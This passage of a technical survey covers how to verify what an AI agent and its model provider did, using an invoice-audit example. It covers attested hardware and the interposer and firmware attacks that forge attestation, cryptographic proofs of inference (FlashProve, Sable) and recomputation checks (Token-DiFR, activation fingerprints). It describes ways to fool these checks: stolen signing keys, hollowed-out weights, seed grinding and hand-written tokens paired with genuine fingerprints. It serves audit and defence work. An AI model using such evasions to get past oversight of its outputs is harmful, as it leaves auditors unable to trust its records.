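| RATS | The roles of the machine that attests, the party that verifies and the party that relies on the result |
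| EAR | A format for the verifier's conclusions |
| SCITT | Entry of the record in a public ledger, so that later changes are visible |
| SLSA | Evidence of how someone built the software |
| SPIFFE | Identities for running programs |

The shared format would help an auditor who has to compare agents on different clouds. TRACE can show what agents did only when their actions pass through the attested software, though OPAQUE's chief executive says more broadly that it can "prove what they actually did". An entry such as "payment policy applied" is also only as reliable as the code that writes it. TRACE doesn't close any other route from the agent's machine to the bank, and whether the trace is complete still depends on who holds the credentials.

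It is too early to judge how widely companies will use TRACE. OPAQUE cites 135,000 downloads of the reference library in ten weeks, but automated build systems can download the same library many times a day. OPAQUE's announcement said the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, would host the technical work. Infosecurity Magazine later corrected its article after learning that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mention of the coalition from their statements.

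### When the host attacks the hardware

All of this evidence depends on the contractor not gaining access to the protected memory or the signing key. According to Asad and colleagues, AMD's design assumes that the company hosting the machine might attack through the software it controls, but won't attack the hardware. The invoice contractor owns the server, so it could attack through either the software or the hardware.

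Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 showed how cheap the hardware attack had become. Each used an *interposer*, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, which read protected data on Intel servers. According to SecurityWeek, it also broke attestation on fully patched AMD machines. A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue used WireTap to extract an attestation key from an Intel SGX server. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, they then used a forged attestation to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain with confidential contracts. The network gave them the secret from which it derives its keys.

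TEE.fail, by much the same team, extended the attack to newer memory and to TDX. In a poster on TEE.fail, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report extracting attestation keys from Intel machines whose status was fully up to date. They spent under $1,000 on equipment, whereas earlier work had put the equipment cost for this kind of attack at around $170,000.

In *DDRop* (September 2026), De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues presented a device that makes a processor read old data as if it were current, and used it to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect on AMD's chips as more limited.

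| Attack | Published | Memory | Equipment | Attestation broken on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* |
| Battering RAM | October 2025 | DDR4 | Under €50 | AMD SEV-SNP | KU Leuven for the cost, SecurityWeek for the effect |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX | Chuang and colleagues |
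| DDRop | September 2026 | DDR5 | Under $200 | Intel TDX | SC Media |

For the invoice audit, a stolen attestation key is worse than a single forged reply. The contractor could run a modified loop with no protection and use the key to sign a report that contains the approved measurement. The certificate chain would be genuine and the reference value would match, so the company would send its bank credentials to the contractor. The company couldn't tell this report from a genuine one, so once it learned of the theft, it would have to doubt every transcript that depends on that chip.

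GPUs are also affected, because their protection relies on the main processor's attestation. Chuang and colleagues passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran AI workloads without protection. An auditor who accepted that evidence would wrongly conclude that the approved model had run in a TEE.

The manufacturers have not treated these attacks as faults they need to fix. After TEE.fail, Intel (2025) maintained that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, although it had acknowledged in a notice about the two earlier attacks that those attacks can reach SGX attestation keys. Intel and AMD also said that DDRop was out of scope. This boundary is defensible for a customer of a large cloud provider, but in the invoice example it excludes attacks by the person the auditor suspects.

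Chuang and colleagues trace their attack to a change Intel made in memory encryption when it raised the amount of memory SGX can protect from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. A software update is unlikely to solve the problem, because Intel has indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing chips that way.

### Attacks that need no physical access

Software attacks are more awkward for the manufacturers, because TEEs are supposed to withstand a host that controls all the other software. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) attacked Milan, the first generation of AMD chips with SEV-SNP. They needed full control of the server's software and firmware, but no physical access to the hardware. They obtained the root secret from which the chip derives its signing keys. This let them forge reports for any firmware version, so an auditor gains nothing by requiring recent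 firmware on these chips.

AMD replied that an internal expert saw no need for action, because the attack builds on a flaw that was already public. That reply doesn't help the auditor, since the contractor chooses which firmware its own server runs. The safest response is probably to refuse all reports from that processor generation. The auditor can do this because the certificates identify the processor family.

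Researchers disclosed two more attacks on AMD's protected virtual machines in a single week. *SKYFALL* lets the host's privileged software read some of a virtual machine's data. Mior is more serious for audits because, as Khandelwal reports in *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, it can also change the virtual machine's memory and fake the signed report. Mior requires control of the server's BIOS and the hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, and a contractor with its own server controls both.

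### Showing where the machine stands

The main response to the physical attacks has been to check who has custody of the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that a standard report shows a chip is genuine but not where it is. A contractor could advertise a well-guarded data centre but run the agent on a server in its own office.

Sakurai's TEE Anchor closes this gap with one more certificate. A cloud provider, or any other organisation with guarded machines, signs the identifier of each of its chips, and the auditor compares that identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. Suppose the contractor forges a report with a key stolen from its office server. The check fails because the manufacturer's certificate ties the key to the office server's chip, whose identifier the provider hasn't signed. In a prototype, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. *Proof of Cloud* uses a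 separate security component in the server for a similar purpose, which Sakurai says takes about 300 to 550 milliseconds to produce each signed statement.

The manufacturers offer narrower versions. Intel has a scheme in which a machine's owner signs the machine's identifier, but it covers only Intel's chips. AMD can issue attestation keys specific to a cloud provider, so that a report shows which provider's machine it came from.

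None of these schemes detects an interposer. They replace trust in the contractor with trust in the provider's guards, staff and supply chain. Battering RAM lists rogue cloud employees, data-centre technicians and police among those who could use an interposer, as well as anyone who can tamper with memory modules before delivery.

Location evidence also gives no protection against Mior if the contractor rents a whole server and controls its BIOS. The company should therefore require a protected virtual machine on hardware that the cloud provider operates, and the provider's certificate for the chip. The auditor then relies on the chip maker and the cloud provider instead of the contractor, and neither has an obvious reason to falsify one company's invoice log.

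## Cryptographic proofs that a committed model produced an output

A web proof can't show whether the provider answered the invoice agent with a cheaper model than it advertises, and attested hardware can show this only while the chip's keys are safe. With *provable inference*, the provider attaches a cryptographic proof that a model with particular weights computed the reply from the agent's prompt.

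The statement has the same form as in a step certificate. The public data are the prompt x, the reply y and a commitment to the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. The witness contains the weights W and every intermediate value of the computation. The equations hold only if

y = M(W, x)

where M is the fixed procedure that turns weights and a prompt into a reply. The provider has to make the proof, because the contractor doesn't have the weights unless the model is open.

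### Turning the model into integers

Language models normally compute with floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round after every operation. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 gives 1,000 if we add from the left, because each 4 is rounded away. If we add the two 4s first, we get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. A GPU's order of additions can depend on how many requests it is processing together, so the same prompt can give slightly different results. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that a single changed token (a word or part of a word) changes every later token.

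A proof system needs each computation to have exactly one correct result, so the provider replaces the model with a version that uses only whole numbers and a fixed rule for each rounding step. With a scale of 100, for example, a weight of 0.4137 becomes 41. Sable, the proof system that Solberg built at MoonMath.ai, multiplies matrices of 8-bit integers.

The integers must also stay within the range of Sable's proof system, which computes modulo a prime of about 2.1 billion. A sum of 32,768 products of 8-bit numbers can reach 529 million, which is below the prime. If a sum could exceed the prime, a dishonest provider could subtract the prime from the correct result and the equations would still hold. Solberg proves bounds for every relation to rule this out.

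### Committing to the weights

The provider commits to the weights before answering any requests. Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve both lengthen the data with a Reed–Solomon code before hashing it into a Merkle tree. The code treats a list of numbers as values of a polynomial and adds the polynomial's values at extra points. If the code doubles the length, changing even one weight changes more than half of the encoded list. The verifier can therefore detect changes by opening relatively few random positions, 153 in Sable's case.

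The commitment fixes the weights but doesn't show that they are any good. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites an attack by Gong, Liu and Li called Hollow-LLM, in which the provider commits to a model of the advertised size but sets many weights to zero, or gives them a simple structure, so that it can skip most of the computation. All the provider's proofs verify, because the replies do come from the committed weights.

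The company therefore needs a reason to believe that the commitment belongs to the model it wants. Anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights if the model is open. For a closed model, the company could test replies that come with proofs, then approve the commitment used to check those proofs. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) describes a similar use that Anthropic suggests, in which independent evaluators confirm that the public gets the model they tested.

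### Proving the matrix products

Models spend most of their computation on multiplying matrices. This is fortunate, because matrix multiplication is one of a few problems with special proofs that are, according to a16z crypto's *Measuring SNARK performance*, vastly faster to produce than general ones. The basic idea works on 2×2 matrices. Suppose a prover claims that C = AB for

```
A = | 1  2 |     B = | 5  6 |     C = | 19  22 |
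    | 3  4 |         | 7  8 |         | 43  50 |
```

Instead of multiplying A by B, the verifier picks a random vector, say r = (10, 3), and compares A(Br) with Cr:

- Br = (5×10 + 6×3, 7×10 + 8×3) = (68, 94)
- A(Br) = (68 + 2×94, 3×68 + 4×94) = (256, 580)
- Cr = (19×10 + 22×3, 43×10 + 50×3) = (256, 580)

The results match. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, Cr would be (256, 583) and the check would fail. The difference is 3 because the second entry of r is 3, so the check would miss this error only if that entry were 0. With entries drawn from 2.1 billion possible values, a wrong C passes with probability at most one in 2.1 billion.

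For matrices with 5,000 rows and columns, computing AB the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while the check takes 75 million. But the verifier needs all three matrices, and one of them contains the provider's weights.

The *sumcheck protocol* removes that need. It reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one value at a random point. Take the entry 43 in C, which is 3×5 + 4×7. The formula a(k) = 3 + k gives the row (3, 4) at k = 0 and k = 1, and b(k) = 5 + 2k gives the column (5, 7). The protocol then goes as follows:

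1. The prover sends the polynomial g(k) = 15 + 11k + 2k², which should equal a(k) × b(k).
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 15 + 28 = 43.
3. The verifier picks a random point, say k = 10, and computes g(10) = 325.
4. The prover shows that a(10) = 13 and b(10) = 25, and the verifier confirms that 13 × 25 = 325.

A prover who claimed 44 would have to send a different polynomial, such as 15 + 12k + 2k². This polynomial passes the second step, because 15 + 29 = 44, but gives 335 at k = 10. As in a step certificate, a random point almost always exposes a false polynomial.

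For longer rows, the protocol writes the position k in binary and replaces one bit per round with a random number, so a row of 4,096 entries takes 12 rounds. The verifier also picks random values for the row and the column, so one run of the protocol covers every entry of C.

At the end, the verifier needs one value from each of the two matrices. For the weight matrix, the prover opens the commitment at the corresponding point and proves that the value is correct. The other matrix came from the previous layer, so its value becomes a new claim about that layer. The proof works backwards in this way from the reply to the prompt, which the auditor has.

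### Tables for the other functions

Between the matrix products, the model rounds, divides and computes functions such as exponentials. Division is easy to check because the prover can supply the quotient and remainder. For example, to prove that 1,240 divided by 500 is 2 with remainder 240, the prover shows that 1,240 = 2 × 500 + 240 and that the remainder is between 0 and 499.

Exponentials have no short formula in additions and multiplications, so the integer model uses a table that lists the output for each possible input. The prover has to show that every input-output pair it used is in the table. In NanoZK, a system described below, these tables have 65,536 entries.

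A method called LogUp proves many lookups together. Suppose each table entry, an input with its output, has a number, and the prover looked up entry 3 twice and entry 5 once. The prover states how often it used each entry, and the verifier checks at a random Z that

1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5) = 2/(Z − 3) + 1/(Z − 5)

The left side has one fraction per lookup, and the right side has one per table entry. If the prover used a false pair with the number 4, the left side would gain the term 1/(Z − 4), which no table entry could balance.

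The only exception is a false pair used exactly p times, where p is the prime modulus. It contributes p/(Z − 4), which is zero modulo p. Sable makes 720 billion lookups for a text of 16,384 tokens, over 300 times its prime, so a pair could appear that often. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into groups of at most 1.07 billion, too few for any pair to appear p times.

### Replacing the verifier's random choices

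The auditor isn't present to pick r, k and Z, so the prover derives them with the Fiat–Shamir transform described earlier. A dishonest provider can therefore change something irrelevant, hash again and repeat until the random points happen to let a false claim pass. A one-in-2.1-billion chance per attempt would be too high, since a computer can try billions of hashes in a short time.

Sable draws its random points from an extended number system with about 2¹²⁴ elements. Solberg puts the chance that a false claim goes undetected at 2⁻¹⁰³. That figure includes a 30-bit puzzle, which requires a cheater to compute about a billion hashes per attempt.

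### Early systems and their costs

Producing these proofs used to take many orders of magnitude more computation than running the model. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), several groups have narrowed the gap in the last two years. ZKML, an early system, took about an hour on 128 virtual processors to produce a proof for a version of GPT-2 with 81 million parameters.

In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang published zkLLM, which can prove outputs of models with up to 13 billion parameters while hiding their weights. In 2025, Qu and colleagues published zkGPT, which proves a run of GPT-2 in under 22 seconds without a GPU. The zkGPT paper reports a time of 15.8 seconds for zkLLM on the same model. zkLLM took 803 seconds on a model with about a hundred times as many parameters, so that figure isn't directly comparable with zkGPT's time.

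| System | Model | Tokens | Hardware | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | LLaMa-2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 | One A100 GPU | 803 s |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | Not stated | 16-core CPU | 21.8 s |
| VerInf | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 1,000 | – | 14.3 hours |
| Attestable | A different model from FlashProve's | – | One H100 GPU | 53 to 77 tokens/s |
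| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | 24 × 1,024 | One H100 GPU | 223 s |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32.5 billion parameters | 4,096 | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s |

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) proves each layer of the model separately. The prover publishes a commitment to each layer's output, and the next layer's proof must start from the same commitment. Hashes link the commitments into a chain. Several machines can prove different layers at once. The proofs for a 12-layer model total only about 83 kilobytes.

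NanoZK's speed on realistic models is a projection. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, at 94 seconds each on a CPU. The smallest standard GPT-2 has a width of 768, for which Wang projects 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for the whole model. Wang also ranks layers by how much errors in them would matter, to help auditors who only have time to check some. Full soundness still requires checking every layer, Wang notes, since a dishonest provider could cheat in any unchecked layer.

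The 14.3-hour figure for VerInf comes from Anthropic's report on FlashProve, as relayed by Infobae. On the same model, FlashProve works out to about 9 seconds of GPU time per 1,000 tokens, more than 5,000 times faster. But Anthropic is comparing its own system with a rival, and it is hard to tell how much of the speedup comes from the method without knowing what hardware VerInf ran on.

The start-up Attestable launched in August 2026 with $20 million in funding. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, it claims to have made practical a kind of proof that people considered impossible. The company labels its benchmarks as alpha results and limits the text to 16,000 tokens, though that is much more than FlashProve allows. It hasn't published its code, so outsiders can't repeat the measurements or check that the proofs are sound.

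Solberg makes the figures more comparable by dividing the proving time by both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. Per parameter per token, zkLLM takes 30.2 picoseconds, FlashProve takes 0.56, and Sable's runs on Qwen2.5 take 0.48 to 0.75. The FlashProve figure counts only the parameters that each token uses. Newer GPUs account for part of the improvement since zkLLM, and Sable also saves work by not hiding the weights.

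### FlashProve

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, and the company released it as open-source research code on 2 November 2026. According to ENTER.CO's *FlashProve*, Anthropic credits its model Claude with finding the improvements. The test model was a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick whose weights a third party had compressed to 4 bits each.

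FlashProve uses the general approach above, with an integer model, lookup tables, Reed–Solomon codes and Merkle trees, and computes modulo a 64-bit prime. Its zero-knowledge proofs hide the weights. Anthropic's team has proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, but the Lean proofs don't cover the fast verifier's code.

Maverick is a *mixture-of-experts* model. Its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router selects which ones process each token. Each token uses only about 16 billion of the 400 billion parameters, so the prover has to prove about 4% as much matrix arithmetic as it would for an ordinary model of that size. At 4 bits each, the weights take up about 200 gigabytes, too much for an 80-gigabyte GPU. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the prover keeps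 them in ordinary memory and streams them through the GPU one layer-sized segment at a time.

Proving time doesn't fall in proportion to the active parameters, though. Solberg also tested Sable on two models from the Qwen3 family. The mixture-of-experts model uses about a tenth as many parameters per token as the dense model, but its proof took 84.7 seconds, compared with 121.8 seconds for the dense model. Some of the work, such as relating each token to earlier ones and handling the commitment to all the weights, doesn't shrink when fewer experts are used.

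Anthropic's measurements for FlashProve are:

| Quantity | Result |
|---|---|
| Proving speed, one H100 with 24 CPU cores | About 110 tokens/s |
| Proof size for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
| Verification, no GPU | 17 s on 24 threads, 21 s on one |
| Commitment that each client downloads | 6.5 MB |
| Setup for each model | About 39 minutes, good for about 16 million requests |
| GPU time compared with vLLM | About 72 times on average, 94 times at the heaviest load |

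The rate of 110 tokens per second includes prompt tokens, so it isn't the speed at which a user would receive a proved reply. It also comes from batches of 24 requests, and each batch takes 223 seconds. A customer would therefore wait several minutes for a proof, even though their share of the GPU time is about 9 seconds.

The 72-times overhead is relative to the time that vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, takes to process prompts. A GPU processes prompts quickly because it can handle many tokens at once, but generating a reply takes longer per token. For a service that writes long replies, the overhead relative to total serving time would probably be lower.

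The setup expires because a commitment that hides the weights can safely support only a limited number of proofs. Solberg gives the limit as 688,127 batches. At 24 requests per batch, this agrees with Anthropic's figure of 16 million requests. One GPU would take almost five years to reach the limit, but a thousand would take less than two days. Repeating the setup takes only 39 more minutes of computation, but it produces a new commitment, and customers would need evidence that it contains the same weights.

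For the invoice agent's three model calls, the auditor would receive about 56 megabytes of proofs and spend about a minute checking them on one processor thread. A coding agent that makes a thousand calls would produce about 19 gigabytes of proofs, which would take almost six hours to check.

The coding agent couldn't use FlashProve anyway, because the prompt and reply together are limited to 1,024 tokens, or roughly two pages of English. Even the invoice agent could exceed this limit after a few long invoices, because each request includes its whole history. The current version of FlashProve also works only with mixture-of-experts models.

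The weights stay secret, but providers must disclose the architecture, including the number and size of layers, which some may not want to do. Infobae adds that the time it takes to generate a proof could leak information about the weights, a risk that Anthropic left out of this version's scope. Song notes that FlashProve also cannot include a provider's secret instructions or a model's hidden reasoning. Many commercial models generate such reasoning before their visible reply, and nobody can recompute the reply without it.

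FlashProve requires *deterministic decoding*, in which the model always picks the highest-scoring token instead of choosing at random. This would stop the contractor from running the same prompt five times and keeping the reply it liked best, because all five would be the same. The auditor would still have to check the prompt, since the contractor could try five different wordings.

By default, a proof covers only the token after the 1,024-token window. To check "Pay invoice 18, 1,240 euros, under A-7", the auditor needs proof of every token. An optional mode checks a whole stored reply, using a looser rule than requiring each token to have the highest score. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic found no measurable difference in speed between the two modes. This is plausible because the model computes scores for every position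 in a single pass once the full text exists.

Solberg points out that FlashProve also accepts a reply that someone has cut short. Suppose the model replied "Pay invoice 18 after confirming the new account number by telephone". The first three words are also a valid sequence of top-scoring tokens, so a proof for "Pay invoice 18" would verify. The auditor should insist on a proof that includes the model's end-of-reply marker.

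### Ordinary replies and the integer model

A FlashProve proof covers the integer version of the model, but providers normally serve a floating-point version. To compare the two, Anthropic used the integer model to score 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point inference. Ticong reports that none of the 192 replies matched the integer model's top choice at every token. The researchers did not run the full proof on these replies.

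This result is less surprising given how quickly small differences add up over a long reply. Solberg cites Anthropic's figures showing that the integer model and a 16-bit version choose different top tokens at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of encyclopedia text. If each position had an independent 6.8% chance of a mismatch, a 100-token reply would match throughout with probability 0.932¹⁰⁰, or less than one in a thousand. This estimate is rough because real mismatches are not independent and a model's own replies are probably more predictable than encyclopedia articles.

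An honest provider serving its usual floating-point model would therefore almost always fail the strict check, so a failure can't count as evidence of fraud. Song adds that failures may also leak secrets. Whether the provider can produce a proof depends on values inside the model, so each failure reveals a little about them.

The looser policy, meant for these replies, accepts tokens that are not the integer model's top choice if they meet a weaker standard. The proof then shows that the committed model, given the preceding text, scored every token well enough to pass, but not that this model wrote the reply.

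That difference could matter for invoice 18. If the integer model scores "Hold" slightly above "Pay" as the first word of its reply, and the policy tolerates the gap, a reply starting with either word can pass. A cheaper model with similar training might also produce many replies that pass, although a very different one should eventually produce a token to which the committed model assigns a low probability.

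The contractor can't exploit this alone with a closed model, because only the provider has the weights needed to make a proof. With an open model such as Maverick, the contractor can run the prover and search for a convenient reply that passes. The auditor should therefore accept only the strict policy for open models, which requires the agent to use the integer model from the start.

### Serving the integer model itself

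Solberg takes this approach with Sable. The server runs exactly the integer function that the proof covers, so an honestly computed reply always matches. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including where it stops. It can also cover random sampling, because the server derives its random choices from a seed the client supplies.

In the invoice example, the client is the contractor, who could try many seeds, so the company should fix the seed, for instance by deriving it from the invoice number. If the prompt is also fixed, only one reply can have a valid proof, and the contractor gains nothing by discarding unwanted replies.

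| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Longest text tested | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What a proof checks | One token, or a stored reply under a looser rule | The whole reply, its sampling and where it stops |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Proof size | About 19 MB | 135 to 346 MiB for Qwen2.5 |
| Verification on one CPU core | 21 s | 19 to 40 s for Qwen2.5 |
| Top token differs from the 16-bit model | 6.8% and 9.4% of positions | 13.7% of positions for Qwen2.5 |

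At public rental prices, a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so proofs for the agent's three model calls would cost about 19 cents. That is little for checking payments of 320 and 1,240 euros, but it would be too much for a free chatbot. Solberg reports that proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as computing the same tokens in Sable's own engine. Compared with a faster 8-bit engine, proving takes about 90 times as long, which is close to what Anthropic reports for FlashProve.

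The integer model is somewhat less accurate than the original. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the integer version of Qwen2.5 scored 81.8%, compared with 83.2% for the 16-bit original. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 88.0%, compared with 88.6%. An ordinary 8-bit version lost at most 0.2 points on either test. A company that has already approved the original model would need to test the integer version separately.

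Sable's proofs gradually reveal the model's weights, and someone who collected about 19,000 proofs could reconstruct the whole model. This doesn't matter if the model is open. Each proof is a few hundred megabytes, which an auditor can handle. Solberg plans to add a second layer of proof that would hide the weights and make the proofs smaller, but has built only parts of it.

### Proving a random sample of the computation

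Proving only part of the computation would take less time. In Lim and Yong's SLP method, the provider commits to the result of every block of the model's computation, then proves a few blocks chosen at random. Song reports that for Llama-2-70B, SLP proved 5 of the 163 blocks in 1,259 seconds. Only three of those five were chosen at random from the model's interior.

Checking so few blocks is safe only if the provider can't choose which ones are checked. If a provider cheats in half of the blocks, three random checks will all miss the cheating about one time in eight. If the provider picks the blocks itself by hashing, it can keep changing its commitment slightly until the sample misses the blocks where it cheated. In SLP, this search takes about 12.5 milliseconds. The method therefore needs a public source of randomness that the provider can't predict or control.

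Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, avoids this by taking many more samples. If half of the work is bad, 105 checks all miss it with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁵. A provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts to cheat then succeeds with probability at most 2⁻⁴¹. The system samples three kinds of work separately, so it needs 315 checks in total. It would need 2,073 to detect cheating with the same probability if only a tenth of the work were bad.

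FlashProve-Next also aims to remove the mismatch between floating-point and integer models. The provider serves its usual model and records the values that pass between operations. For each sampled operation, the proof recomputes the result from the recorded inputs and checks that it matches the recorded output to within the real hardware's rounding error. Errors can't build up across operations because each check starts from recorded values. In calibration tests on five models, none of about 1.8 million honestly computed blocks of matrix arithmetic failed the check.

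The system is at an early stage. Song is the preprint's only author, and its main proof of a whole reply, from a model with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time. For the largest model tested, which had 30 billion parameters, Song proved only one component and disclosed the weights involved.

By default, FlashProve-Next tolerates bad results in just under half of the computation and violations of the sampling rule in just under half of the reply's tokens. These limits are strict enough to catch a provider that saves money by sending the whole request to a cheaper model. They don't protect the invoice company against a changed decision. Replacing "Hold" with "Pay" may take only one token, and Song excludes such small changes from the guarantee.

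## Cheaper checks by recomputing and comparing

An auditor who has the prompt and the model's weights can check a reply without a proof, by running the model again. If the transcript records the reply "Pay invoice 18, 1,240 euros, under A-7", the same prompt should produce that reply again. The check takes about as much computation as the original call, while the proofs in the previous section take at least 40 times as much. But a model doesn't always give the same reply to the same prompt, even when it is run honestly.

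### Why honest runs differ

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions, as the previous section showed, and this can change an agent's decision. Suppose a model that keeps three significant digits computes its score for the word "Pay" as the sum of 1,000, 6 and −1,000. If it adds from the left, 1,006 rounds to 1,010, and the score is 10. If it cancels the two large numbers first, the score is 6. If "Hold" scores 8, the model outputs "Pay" with the first order and "Hold" with the second. Real models keep more digits, so the order matters only when two words are almost tied, but a long reply has many near ties.

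Nobody normally records the order. It depends on the type of GPU, the kernels (the small programs that run on it) and the batch size (the number of requests it processes together). In a mixture-of-experts model, other customers' requests can also affect which experts process a token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test by He and Thinking Machines Lab in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off and gave 80 different replies.

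*Batch-invariant* kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With the same model, software and type of GPU, two runs then agree to the last bit, so the auditor only has to check whether the replies are identical. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* reports that EigenAI achieves bit-exact inference on a fixed GPU type with negligible loss of speed, but this claim is second-hand. A larger obstacle than speed may be that the auditor needs the provider's exact set-up, and many providers use several types of GPU and their own kernels. For those providers, the auditor needs a test that tolerates small differences.

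### Scoring each token against a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, uses the way most software picks a random token. The model gives every possible token a score. The software adds a random number to each score, multiplied by a *temperature* that controls how much chance matters, and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a seed, so an auditor who knows the seed can reproduce them. At temperature 1, the first word of the reply about invoice 18 might come out like this:

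| Token | Model's score | Random number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| Pay | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The auditor expects "Pay". The test score for a token is the highest total minus the total of the token the provider reported, so "Pay" gets 0 and "Hold" gets 2.4 − 2.1 = 0.3. Rounding differences move the totals only slightly and usually change the top token only in a near tie, so most mismatches from an honest provider score close to zero. A different model produces larger gaps more often. The method caps extreme scores so a few outliers don't dominate the average.

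The auditor can check a finished reply by running the model once over the prompt and reply together, instead of regenerating the reply one token at a time. This often processes tokens three to five times as fast as generating them. More than 98% of tokens from an honest provider exactly match the auditor's recomputed tokens. The auditor averages the token scores over a batch and raises an alarm if the average is above a threshold set from honest runs.

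Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with about a million tokens per configuration. The table shows the results for the hardest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, when the honest runs came from several GPU set-ups. The scores count only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection.

| Deviation | 100 tokens | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
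|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.792 | 0.977 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Stored values for earlier tokens compressed to 8 bits | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.718 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.499 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.498 |

The abstract reports a value above 0.999 for detecting 4-bit compression within 300 tokens, but that figure doesn't limit the false-alarm rate. Keeping false alarms below 1% takes closer to 1,000 tokens. In this setting, the method misses the temperature change altogether, though it detects the change within a few thousand tokens when the auditor uses the same hardware and software as the provider. Detection takes many tokens because a slightly altered model often picks the same token as the original more than 95% of the time.

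The shared seed also makes Token-DiFR hard to cheat. A simpler test measures how likely the model was to produce each token, without using the seed. A provider with a compressed model can pass that test by adjusting the temperature until the average likelihood looks right, but this did not work against Token-DiFR.

Sampling at temperature zero uses no randomness, so there is no seed to share and anyone with the weights can test a public service. Karvonen and colleagues tested five providers of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Two had about the divergence scores expected from their advertised precision, and the other three diverged more. Two of those three used an older conversation format, which probably explains much of the gap, so a high divergence score isn't proof of cheating. A low score can also mislead, because a provider could run the full model only for requests at temperature zero.

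The invoice agent's three replies contain perhaps 50 tokens, too few to detect a compressed model, so the company would have to pool replies from many invoices. It would also have to set the seeds itself, for the same reason as with Sable. The model would have to be open, because only the provider can run the test if the weights are secret.

### Fingerprints of the computation

The provider can make detection faster by also sending a fingerprint of the model's *activations*, the intermediate values it computes for each token. These values differ slightly between two models even when both pick the same token.

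TOPLOC, a method that Ong and colleagues published in 2025, records the positions and values of the 128 largest activations in the last layer and encodes them as a polynomial. The auditor runs the model over the same text and compares its activations with the record. Karvonen and colleagues' own method, Activation-DiFR, reduces the activations to a few numbers per token by multiplying them by a random matrix. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected 4-bit compression almost perfectly from four tokens, with a false alarm rate under 1%, so one reply from the invoice agent would be enough. It matched TOPLOC's accuracy with 25% to 75% less data.

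Both methods miss the cheat that matters most for invoice 18. A dishonest provider can write "Pay" by hand, run the correct model over the text and send the resulting fingerprint. The auditor's fingerprint will match, because the model produces the same activations whenever it reads that text. A fingerprint shows that the right model processed the words, but not that it chose them. This cheat doesn't save any computation, since the provider still has to run the full model, but it takes little effort for someone who wants a particular payment to go through. Token-DiFR checks whether the model chose the words, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining it with fingerprints where the stakes are high.

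### Committing first and checking a few layers

With fingerprints, the auditor still needs a GPU that can run the whole model. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The provider computes a polynomial that passes through all the activations it wants to commit to, and publishes a short commitment to that polynomial. The auditor picks which layers and positions to check only after the commitment is published. The provider then reveals the values there, with proofs that they match the commitment, and the auditor compares them with its own recomputation from the public weights, allowing for rounding.

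In a test with a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2, this took the provider 99 milliseconds after a 10.2-second inference, or about 1% extra. The auditor needed 12 milliseconds and no GPU. The method detected 96% of the attacks that Baser and colleagues tried, compared with 83% for TOPLOC. TOPLOC checks only the last layer, and they designed some of the attacks to leave that layer almost unchanged.

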